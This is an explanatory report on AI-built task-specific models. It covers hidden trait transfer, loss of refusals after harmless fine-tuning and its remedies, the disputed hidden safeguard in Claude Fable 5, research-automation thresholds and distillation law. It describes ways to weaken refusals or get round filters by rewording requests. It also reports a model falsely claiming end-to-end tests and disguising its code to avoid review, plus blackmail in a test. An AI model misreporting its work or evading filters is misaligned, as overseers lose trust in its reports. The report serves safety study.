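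Filtering can work less well than expected even when nobody has deliberately planted a trait. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* examines three traits that a Gemini model inherited through supervised fine-tuning: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing the examples that displayed them worked "surprisingly poorly". The cause is far from settled, and subliminal learning is only one of the seven possible reasons the researchers discuss.

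Selecting training data, as a filter does, can itself create a trait. Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They trained models on truly random numbers and changed the models' favourite animal by leaving certain numbers out of the training signal. The numbers that worked differed from model to model. Hu, Koyejo and Potts produced flattering or malicious models by training them on chosen parts of an existing dataset, and this also worked on models other than the one used to choose the data. In both cases, people made the selection to produce the trait. It is an open question whether a builder with a trait of its own would pass it on merely by picking the examples it prefers, and the answer matters for systems like Pioneer Agent.

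The training data cannot show whether a student has picked up a trait, so someone has to examine the student itself. Draganov and colleagues asked their student models directly about their preferences and had another model judge whether anything seemed wrong. The judge flagged every student with the ordinary form of the trait, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of evaluations. The questions were much less effective when the trait appeared only in response to a trigger. Petri, an automated audit tool, barely distinguished the altered models from the clean one.

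Cloud and colleagues' control allows a more sensitive comparison. A developer can train a second student in the same way on data from a different teacher, then ask both students the same questions. The extra training run is cheap at Pioneer Agent's prices. A person still has to think of questions outside the model's job. The tester also has to use the system prompt the model will have when deployed, because a student that has picked up a preference for wolves may look normal under any other prompt, as in Nief and colleagues' table.

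## Loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning

A student can also lose refusals that its developers wanted it to keep. Many projects start from chat models trained to decline requests for help with crime or violence. Further training can weaken this tendency even if every training example is harmless and nobody wants a less safe model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported this effect in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo after training them on ordinary collections of instructions and answers. They suggested that the models might forget their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against it.

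### How much ordinary data can do

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect on a larger scale. They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless datasets, producing 138 versions, and sent each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained three times on 1,600 examples from each dataset, using LoRA.

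| Training data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 34.4–59.0% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 34.0–57.6% |
| Code-Alpaca (programming requests) | 35.8–42.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.3% |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 1.0–1.4% |

Narrow question-and-answer data did little harm here, which is encouraging for task-specific models, but the type of data does not reliably predict the harm. The same mathematics problems raised the rate by 23 to 35 points in another model, OLMo-2-13B. Chance also matters, since runs that differed only in their random seed had rates as much as 26 points apart. The effect also occurs without LoRA. When Cao and colleagues trained all of Llama's parameters on the three instruction datasets, the model answered 53.5 to 84.4% of the harmful requests.

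### Four datasets with the same answers

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for which harmless data weaken refusals. Chat models refuse some harmless requests because they sound dangerous. Fine-tuning on helpful answers to such requests teaches the model to answer them, and this may carry over to requests that really are harmful. In one of their examples, the request is for the difference between two "malicious computer programs", and the answer explains viruses and worms.

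Their most controlled experiment, from October 2026, had four steps:

1. They took 100 harmless instructions, with their answers, from a cleaned version of Alpaca.
2. They selected four rewrites of each instruction, each more likely than the last to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse. The answers stayed the same.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each of the four resulting datasets, for the same number of steps.
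4. They sent each copy 520 harmful requests, and a Gemini model rated every reply for harmfulness.

The ratings follow a scale from Qi and colleagues, on which 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit harmful help. The reported score is the average over all requests, so a score of 2 can mean that three quarters of the replies were clear refusals and a quarter gave full help.

| Training data | Prompts the model refused before training | Harmfulness after training |
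|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.01 |
| Original instructions | – | 1.00 |
| First set of rewrites | 6% | 1.07 |
| Second set | 18% | 1.62 |
| Third set | 49% | 1.72 |
| Fourth set | 88% | 2.03 |

Fine-tuning on the original data barely changed the score, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the loss of refusals. The answers were the same in every dataset, so the rise must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance. Wang and colleagues trained only once on each dataset, and the small increase from 1.62 to 1.72 could easily be due to chance. The overall trend is more credible because a larger experiment also found it. The model scored 2.82 after training on 1,000 rewritten examples, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary ones, and two other models showed the same pattern.

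A content filter would not have caught the problem. Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful material, flagged none of the 1,000 rewritten examples and 0.6% of the ordinary ones, even though the rewritten dataset was more damaging.

How the instructions provoke a refusal also matters. In another test, Wang and colleagues added four alarming keywords to each harmless instruction. When they scattered the words through the text, the model refused 91% of the instructions before training and failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests afterwards. When they put the same words at the end, it refused 94% of the instructions before training but failed to refuse only 5% of harmful requests afterwards. They think the model could learn to ignore words at the end, whereas scattered words forced it to become less likely to refuse in general.

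That account is plausible but unproven. To test it, Wang and colleagues kept the rewritten instructions and replaced the answers with refusals, which should have left the model safe. The model did stop answering harmful requests, but the two versions they tried also refused 66.5% and 100% of ordinary requests, so the test was inconclusive.

The effect depends heavily on the share of such examples in the dataset. In mixtures of 1,000 examples, a smaller Llama model failed to refuse 15% of harmful requests when half the examples were rewritten, 30% when seven tenths were, and 94% when all were. A few alarming-sounding requests in a customer-service dataset would probably have little effect. The risk should be greater in fields such as computer security or toxicology, where many ordinary questions sound dangerous.

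The two studies appear to conflict, because Alpaca data did great damage to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one and almost none in the other. Cao and colleagues used the uncleaned version, more examples, a larger adapter and twice the learning rate. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists aggressive training settings among the causes that earlier researchers proposed, and such settings may well explain part of the gap. The loss of refusals seems to depend on the settings as well as the data, and an automated builder often chooses both.

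### What the model still recognises

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. For each original model, they trained a simple classifier to make this distinction from the model's activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

At the last token of the request, the classifier separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models. The last token before the reply belongs to the fixed markers that chat software places between a user's message and the answer. At that token, the classifier missed a median of 39% of the harmful requests in the models with weakened refusals. These models still encoded whether a request was harmful, but this led less reliably to a refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that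 process sound.

This is evidence against simple forgetting, though it doesn't show that the change before the reply causes the loss. The separation was also near-perfect partly because the harmful and harmless requests in the test came from different collections. The classifier was weaker on requests from new sources, even in the original models. But a developer could keep such a classifier as an alarm that still works after fine-tuning, at least on familiar kinds of requests.

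### Teachers that refuse, and models that see

A teacher model that refuses harmful requests doesn't prevent its student from losing refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small chat models to match larger models' output probabilities on harmless instructions. On one safety test, the share of harmful requests that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma student answered rose from 16% to 51%, close to the 53% reached with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

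Leaving out the chat markers during training kept the rate at 19%, but the student's instruction-following score rose only from 22.4 to 23.6, compared with 30.2 when the markers were included. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format, but their Gemma results don't support this. The rate was 18% when only the student used the markers and 51% when the teacher used them too.

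Adding a teacher's refusals to the training data does not always prevent the loss of refusals either. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students became less safe after training on safe replies from OpenAI's o1-mini. The paper suggests that distillation magnified small weaknesses in the teacher, against which 3.1% of attacks succeeded.

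Models that accept images need a separate test with images. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (February 2026), Gulati and Raval trained Gemma 3 4B on photographs of faces paired with racist replies. This data was harmful, so the experiment isn't evidence about harmless fine-tuning, but it shows that a text-only test can miss misalignment. The model answered questions unrelated to the training data, and an AI judge scored the worst of three replies to each from 0 to 100 for misalignment. With a rank-128 adapter, the model averaged 70.71 on questions about images and 41.19 on text alone. With a rank-8 adapter, it averaged 39.12 and 1.19, so a text-only test would have found almost no misalignment. The 39.12 warrants some caution because the paper reports the same figure for a different experiment, in which 10% of the data was harmful.

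### Two remedies and their costs

Both remedies below rely on the finding that refusal corresponds to particular directions in a model's activations. Researchers can estimate such a direction the same way they estimate the steering vectors for cats, by comparing the model's activations on harmful requests with those on harmless ones.

RefusalGuard, which Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, presented in May 2026, protects these directions during training. The model's own parameters stay fixed, and small added modules learn to edit its activations. Training minimises

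L = task loss + λ ‖P δ‖²

where δ is an edit, P keeps only the part of it that lies along the refusal directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If an edit moves the activations by 3 units along a refusal direction and 4 units at right angles to it, the penalty is 9λ, and the 4 units cost nothing.

| Model and harmless training data | Harmful requests answered: LoRA | Harmful requests answered: RefusalGuard | Task accuracy: LoRA | Task accuracy: RefusalGuard |
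|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, school mathematics | 42.0% | 5.0% | 78.0% | 74.3% |

The protection lowered task accuracy by between 1.7 and 3.7 points. In a harsher test with ten harmful training examples, it lowered Llama's score on school mathematics by 9 points.

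These figures may not carry over well to other settings. Cao and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the same mathematics and medical datasets and found almost no loss of refusals, so the problem that RefusalGuard solves may depend heavily on Asif and Amiri's settings. Asif and Amiri's safety measures also disagree with each other. After the mathematics training, the protected Llama refused 96.5% of harmful requests, yet 24% of its replies received a top harmfulness rating. Many replies may have contained a refusal and then helped anyway, or the judge may have been wrong. If the judge was right, the protection is far less complete than the table suggests.

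The second remedy, SPECTRA, repairs a finished model without retraining it. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (November 2026) take the refusal direction r from the original chat model and change some of the fine-tuned model's weight matrices W to

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

The matrix's output changes from h to h + βr, where β = α rᵀ Π h. Π keeps the part of the output that is most active on harmful requests, and α sets the strength. The push towards refusal, βr, should therefore be strong for harmful requests and close to zero for others.

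Chhabra and colleagues applied this to five public models specialised in medicine, law or finance. The largest improvement was in a Gemma 2 finance model, which answered 72% of harmful finance requests before the repair and 7% after. Its score on finance questions fell from 68.0% to 66.7%, and it lost 5 points on a general reading test, the worst loss in the study. Its refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 1.3 percentage points. The other models' scores in their specialist fields changed by between −2 and +3 points. A Llama 2 finance model improved much less, from answering 8.5% of harmful finance requests to answering 7.1%. Each model also needed its own settings, so somebody has to tune and test the repair.

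### Refusals in an automated build

Pioneer Agent searches for the training pipeline with the highest task score, and refusing to help with a burglary doesn't raise that score. If two attempts do equally well on the task but one answers 30% more harmful requests, nothing in the search favors the safer one. Because changing the random seed alone can produce differences of up to 26 points, chance may determine which one is selected.

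The search could even weaken refusals. Suppose a pest-control company's deployed model refuses to explain how a rat poison works. The log records this as a failure, and the builder writes a corrected example that pairs the alarming but harmless request with a helpful answer. The correction is sensible, but many such examples would resemble Wang and colleagues' most damaging dataset. Nobody seems to have tested whether repeated corrections like this weaken refusals.

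A developer can make safety a condition of the search, just as Pioneer Agent's repair mode limits the number of newly broken answers:

maximise f(π), subject to c(π) ≤ c₀ and u(π) ≤ u₀

where f is the task score of pipeline π, c is the share of harmful requests that the student answers, and u is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. People would set the limits c₀ and u₀. The second condition is necessary because a model that refuses everything passes the first, as Wang and colleagues' failed check showed. A few hundred requests of each kind would add little to the cost of a training run, and the builder should not be able to see them.

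A student that starts from a base model has few refusals to lose, because refusals come mostly from post-training. This was true of the base models in PostTrainBench and in Pioneer Agent's run with Llama 3.2-3B. Testing such a student before and after training could show no decline in refusals even if it answers almost anything. It is better to compare the student with the official chat version of the same model. RefusalGuard would not help much here, because it preserves refusals that already exist. The developer has to add safety training or start from the chat version.

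### Students that only output labels

Losing refusals matters most for students that write free text, such as replies to customers or medical explanations. A student that can only output "billing", "refund" or "delivery" cannot explain how to rob a bank. Refusing may even be a fault in a student that only outputs labels, since one that sorts abusive messages has to label them however unpleasant they are.

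The surrounding software has to enforce the restriction, though. If it accepts only the three labels and discards everything else, harmful text never reaches the user. But if users can send their own instructions to a chat model with a sorting adapter and read its raw output, the model needs the same safety tests as any other chatbot.

A student model that labels messages does harm when it labels them wrongly, and a good average score can hide these errors. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 messages report a stolen account and belong under "fraud". A student that labels all 50 "billing" and gets everything else right is 99.5% accurate, but it fails the customers who most need help. A refusal test would not detect these errors.

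Such errors can come from the teacher. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that students copied their teachers' wrong answers disproportionately, and more so when training gave the teacher's outputs more weight. A developer should check the teacher's mistakes on rare but serious cases before the teacher labels thousands of examples, and then measure the student's errors on those cases separately. In the example, that means collecting enough real fraud reports for a test and having a person decide how many the student may miss.

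## Claude Fable 5 and developers' limits on building models with AI

A company can test its small model carefully and still depend on another developer's large model to build it. That developer decides which kinds of work the large model will help with. In June 2026 Anthropic limited how much its newest model would help people build other models, and at first it planned not to tell the affected users.

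### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same parameters as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of vetted partners could use, but has extra safeguards. When a request touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt at distillation, an older, weaker model answered instead and the user saw a notice.

The 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic reports a model's abilities and safety tests, also described a safeguard that worked differently. It covered "frontier LLM development", and the card's examples were pretraining pipelines (pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of making a language model), distributed training infrastructure (which spreads the work over many chips) and the design of machine-learning accelerators (chips built for such calculations). According to the original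 passage, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison (2026)), Fable 5 would still answer these requests but less effectively, and users would get no notice.

The card named three methods as examples:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors shift the model's activations, as in the experiments with cat-loving teachers.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of parameters. LoRA is one form of it, so the technique that makes a model better at one job could also make it worse at one.

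Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could be large. If they sent as many requests as the average customer, the safeguard would weaken about 30% of the answers they received. Organisations that train large models probably send far more requests than average, so the true share was probably lower, but it can't be calculated from the 0.03% figure alone.

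Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, revised on 11 June, gives the company's reasons for limiting such work. Anthropic worries about speeding up AI development as a whole, and in particular about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally strong safeguards. It says it is uncertain how severe these risks are. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic argues that an enforced limit would slow down the developers most willing to break that rule.

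### Objections and the reversal

Researchers began to object within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) includes several complaints. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limit "appalling" and "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to develop an AI scientist, feared that researchers using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

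Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic's policy didn't fit its stated aim. If Anthropic wants to slow down the improvement of AI by AI, he wrote, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", and power would be less concentrated. Howard himself doesn't want a slowdown.

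The argument only partly succeeds. Other developers could use Fable 5 to build a better model, so the frontier could still advance. But Howard is right that a limit on outsiders does nothing about the acceleration inside Anthropic, where staff use these models heavily. His objection doesn't defeat Anthropic's other reason, because a company that trusts its own safeguards more than its rivals' can help itself and not them without contradiction. Whether outsiders should accept that reason depends on whether they share Anthropic's confidence in itself. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in holding competitors back.

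On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now go to Claude Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. The restriction stayed in place. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this kind of restriction entirely.

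Anthropic explained, in comments Willison also published, that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic expected it to catch very few harmless requests by mistake. The company had hidden the safeguard so that it could release Fable 5 quickly.

Showing users when a request has gone to the weaker model makes the limit easier to get round. They can reword the request, or split it into harmless-looking parts, until Fable 5 answers, and each attempt tells them more about where the limit lies. Soon afterwards, Fable 5's other safeguards had a similar problem. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a technique for getting round them prompted US export controls, and that the models came back by 1 July with a classifier that blocks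 the technique in more than 99% of cases.

Secrecy would probably have been least effective against the developers Anthropic worried about most. A large laboratory could have given Fable 5 training problems that the laboratory had already solved, compared the answers with its own, and noticed if they were suspiciously poor. It could also have read the system card. A small company without its own solutions for comparison would have been much less likely to notice poor answers.

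### What a hidden limit would do to an automated build

A weakened answer is harder to detect when no person reads it. Suppose a builder like Pioneer Agent has a plan that would produce a student that scores 80%, but a hidden safeguard makes the builder write slightly worse training code, and the student scores 70%. The builder takes the low score as evidence against the plan and tries something else. The log contains a failed experiment with no sign of the real cause, so a person who checks it later would draw the same wrong conclusion.

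Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app, raised a similar worry about ordinary software development in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). He points out that a software developer who gets bad advice could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had intervened. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues more broadly that AI developers publish documents about how they train their models to behave, but a safeguard added while a model is running can change that behaviour. Forethought therefore wants AI developers to give guarantees about how they run their models as well.

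The revised safeguard solves most of this problem. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker model takes over automatically and the user sees which model answered. By default, programs that call Fable 5 directly, as an automated builder would, get a refusal with a category that gives the reason. Developers can set another model to answer instead, and the response then records the switch.

An unattended builder needs instructions for this situation. If its program doesn't handle refusals, a 12-hour run may stop partway. If the program accepts the weaker model, the run continues, but Fable 5 may have planned the data and Opus 4.8 written the training code. Anyone comparing two runs would need to know which model did which step. A builder might also learn to reword a refused request until it passes, which would be another case of an agent working around a rule to finish its task.

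### Small specialists and frontier research

Anthropic states that the filter should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on one chip to sort customer messages, for example, involves no pretraining pipeline, large network of chips or chip design. Fortune (2026) gave an example much broader than Anthropic's wording, in which a researcher uses Fable 5 "to build their own AI" and gets a less capable model instead. Read literally, that would cover every project in the earlier sections.

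The line is hard to apply because it depends on scale and purpose, which a filter often can't detect from a single request. Ready trained his own system for ranking search results. He also fine-tunes CLIP, a model that links images with text, which he says was frontier research only five years earlier. Some small projects also match the card's examples quite closely.

| Request | Why it resembles frontier work | Why it isn't frontier work |
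|---|---|---|
| Design a chip that recognises 35 keywords using 7.5 millionths of a watt | The chip is a machine-learning accelerator | It can run only a tiny model |
| Train a hypernetwork on 6 billion tokens, as SHINE's developers did | It needs a large text collection and a long training run | The result adapts an existing model |
| Spread the fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter open model over several chips | It needs distributed training | The expensive stage of training is already complete |

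A laboratory may well test a new idea for training its largest model on a small one first, because a failed run costs less. Its questions to Fable 5 about that experiment could be identical to a student's questions about a hobby project. A classifier that allows every question about small models would therefore miss some frontier research, and one strict enough to catch that research would also block some hobbyists.

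Anthropic's estimate that the filter affects 0.03% of traffic doesn't show how often its flags are wrong. Because requests about frontier development are so rare, most flags could be false even if the filter seldom flags other requests. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 out of 10 million requests are about frontier development, and a filter catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one in 5,000 of the others, or about 2,000 requests. It would flag about 2,900 requests in total, or 0.029% of traffic, and more than two thirds of those flags would be false.

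In the revised card, Anthropic admits that it put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and promises to improve precision later. Its spokesperson also warned of more false alarms while the company refined the filters. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Now that the limit is visible, outsiders could measure part of the problem by sending Fable 5 a few hundred requests of the kind that PostTrainBench's agents had to handle and counting how many it refuses.

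Someone building a small specialist model is probably more likely to trigger one of the other filters, such as those for cybersecurity and biology. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to another model, which means fewer than 5% did. Sessions and requests are different units, but 5% is so much larger than 0.03% that cybersecurity and biology may account for most of the switches. A company training a small model to recognise malicious software or sort questions about poisons could trigger those filters with its training data, whatever the model's size.

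Knowing more about the customer would help a developer more than interpreting each request better. A developer that knows a customer rents one chip for ten hours can be fairly confident that the customer isn't pretraining a frontier model. Anthropic already checks customers in other fields. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. A similar check for model builders would reduce false alarms, but it would add paperwork and require them to tell Anthropic about products that may compete with its own.

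### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The Fable 5 safeguard limits what customers can do and is separate from Anthropic's threshold for what its models can do in AI research. Anthropic introduced the safeguard even though it had judged that the underlying model did not cross that threshold.

The threshold covers models that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. AI is one of these fields, along with energy, robotics and weapons. Anthropic mainly asks whether a new model could substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones, and whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of Anthropic's progress.

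Anthropic answered no to both for Mythos 5 in June. The card gives examples of the model's weaknesses that would worry anyone planning to leave a builder unattended. In one, Claude reported that it had tested some work from end to end when it had not. A builder that did this would deliver a student model with a made-up test result. In another, Claude tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review.

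Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model rates its AI research abilities as comparable to Mythos 5's and concludes, on the same two grounds, that Opus 5 doesn't cross the threshold either.

Anthropic updated the definition in August in its *Risk Report* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the report at length, found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). Under the new definition, a doubling of the pace counts as an early warning. Anthropic is concerned about a far more extreme feedback loop, in which AI research speeds itself up until one year brings the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale.

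The report also includes a test of whether models could replace researchers. The test uses technical problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, excluding those that the earlier Mythos Preview could reliably handle, and measures how often a model finds the underlying cause. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased internal model scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Both models are well below that, though finding the cause of a known problem is only one part of research.

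The pace of progress is harder to judge. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, according to Anthropic, AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The company's clearest tests could also no longer detect improvements because models already did so well on them, so the decision depends more on judgement. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic or any other leading developer to change its threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

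### The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again concluded that the model didn't cross the threshold. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested it before release and thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but wasn't certain. METR made these observations in September and wasn't paid for them. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

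Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disagreed with Anthropic's decision. He cited a separate assessment, published a few days earlier, in which METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3.

If this factor measures the same thing as Anthropic's threshold, the model is just below the threshold. At 1.9 times the old pace, a year's progress takes about 6.3 months, roughly ten days longer than at twice the pace. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. Anthropic's conclusion may still be correct, since the threshold requires a doubling that is sustained and due to AI. But such a close decision isn't very reassuring, especially when the company making it also wants to release the model.

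Full automation would raise safety problems besides speed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists poisoning the training data of future models as one way a misaligned model could do serious harm.

### OpenAI's category and why a small specialist falls short

OpenAI tracks a similar risk under the name "AI self-improvement". The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets its safety thresholds, defines two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can improve AI without human researchers. Evidence could be an agent better than any human research scientist, or a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

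OpenAI's "Critical" level allows acceleration to five times the old pace, compared with twice the old pace for Anthropic's threshold. A model can reach OpenAI's "High" level without replacing researchers, because an assistant can be extremely useful while a person still decides what to investigate.

Building a small task-specific model doesn't meet any of these definitions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 could already do it, and Anthropic has since judged that much stronger models don't cross its threshold, so that ability alone can't be enough to cross it. Researchers at a leading laboratory also have to decide which questions are worth asking and recognise when an unexpected result matters.

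The finished task-specific model is also of little use for further research. People worry about self-improvement because each generation of models could help build a better one, but a model that sorts customer messages can't improve the model that built it.

Skill at training small models is still relevant evidence, because an agent that quickly gets better at it could also help with larger models. METR considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, based partly on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. But this is evidence about the agent's abilities, and a company that uses the agent to make one specialist model hasn't advanced frontier AI.

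A small specialist model can matter much more for a different threshold. Anthropic gave Opus 5 a set of RNA sequences with measured scores and asked it to build a model that predicts the scores of other sequences, then design new sequences with high scores. Opus 5 had a graphics processor and two hours of tool use. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given the same task to 57 people, among the strongest candidates in machine learning for biology in the United States, who had two to three hours. In both prediction and design, Opus 5's average score was higher than the scores of at least three quarters of these people.

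Pioneer Agent and PostTrainBench lacked this kind of comparison with human specialists. The comparison slightly favours Claude, because Anthropic tested several versions from different stages of training and reported the highest score. In a related test, Opus 5 had a day and one chip to train a model of virus proteins. It did better than Mythos 5 with two of the three training datasets, which Anthropic attributes to its more decisive handling of misleading training data.

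Anthropic runs these tests because designing biological sequences could be a step towards a weapon. It treats success as an early sign that isn't sufficient on its own, and it concluded that Opus 5 doesn't cross its threshold for novel biological weapons. The risk comes from what the specialist model predicts, so a small model that is cheap to train can still pose it.

Opus 5 did much worse on a longer project. Anthropic gave an early version 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Opus 5 failed in both of its runs. In one, it dropped the requirement that the designs not attach to the second protein, and delivered only 17 designs, unranked. Three runs are too few to compare the models, but the results fit Anthropic's view that success on a short,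 well-defined task doesn't show that a model can work as a researcher.

### Distillation without permission

Fable 5's publicly announced filters also screen for attempts at distillation. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and many of the projects in the earlier sections used it. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks in July, reportedly calling it a standard technique. It is a standard technique, but the complaint is about whose outputs the companies used and whether they had permission.

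Reuters reported in November 2026 that, according to one US official, the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. All three were unnamed, and each side has an interest in having its account believed.

Experiments with small models make both views plausible. Training on R1's reasoning improved DeepSeek's small models more than reinforcement learning did, but in the tool-selection study the two methods worked about equally well. Neither result shows how much training on a rival's answers improves a very large model. Measuring that would take two large training runs that differ only in whether they include those answers. This would be expensive, and a company accused of distillation has little reason to publish the result.

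A developer of small specialist models needs to know whether a filter or a contract counts its work as competition. A model that only chooses between "billing", "refund" and "delivery" hardly competes with Claude, but one that writes general-purpose code might. The two projects can look alike from the outside in their early stages, because both send thousands of similar requests and save the answers. Volume helps to tell them apart. Prompt2Model collected 5,000 examples for a task, whereas DeepSeek used 800,000 to train its small general reasoning models. But a company can make a large collection look like many small ones by spreading its requests over many accounts.

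A builder can also choose its own teacher without anyone noticing. Pioneer Agent compares teachers by the student's score, which doesn't reflect what the teachers' developers allow. DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly permits distillation, but commercial providers often set conditions. Someone should therefore give the builder a list of permitted teachers before it starts, because removing one teacher's influence afterwards would mean retraining the student.

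## The EU AI Act and New York's RAISE Act: who answers for a small derived model

A law can apply to anyone who puts a model on the market, while a developer's terms bind only the customers who accept them. The EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act both contain rules that might cover a small model made by, or from, a large one. In practice, the legal duties attached to a small task-specific model depend mostly on how it is used, and of the two laws, only the EU's imposes any.

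### The provider behind the builder

The AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider". The Act's definition, quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), covers a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free. A builder is not a person or a body of any kind, so it cannot be the provider, however many of the six decisions it makes.

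The words "has one developed" matter most for an automated build. The European Commission's help page for the Act says that whoever trains a model is not necessarily in charge of its development, and that regulators have to look at each case, including the contracts. In one example from the guidelines, company A has company B develop a general-purpose model and then markets it, which makes A the provider. The same reasoning should apply to a company that gives Pioneer Agent a task description and sells the result under its own name, even though Claude chose the data.

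Several companies can have duties at once. Suppose a retailer uses Pioneer Agent to turn Llama 3.2-3B into a system that sorts customer messages. Anthropic is responsible for Claude, Meta for the original Llama, and the retailer for the sorting system. Fastino's position is less clear because it runs the training platform. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may help decide who has modified a model fine-tuned through an online service. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends that providers and their licensees deal with such questions in their contracts.

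Keeping a general-purpose model in-house doesn't always avoid these duties, because internal use counts as placing the model on the market if the model is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. The guidelines don't cover liability law, so they don't settle who must compensate someone harmed by a wrong answer.

### When a small model counts as general-purpose

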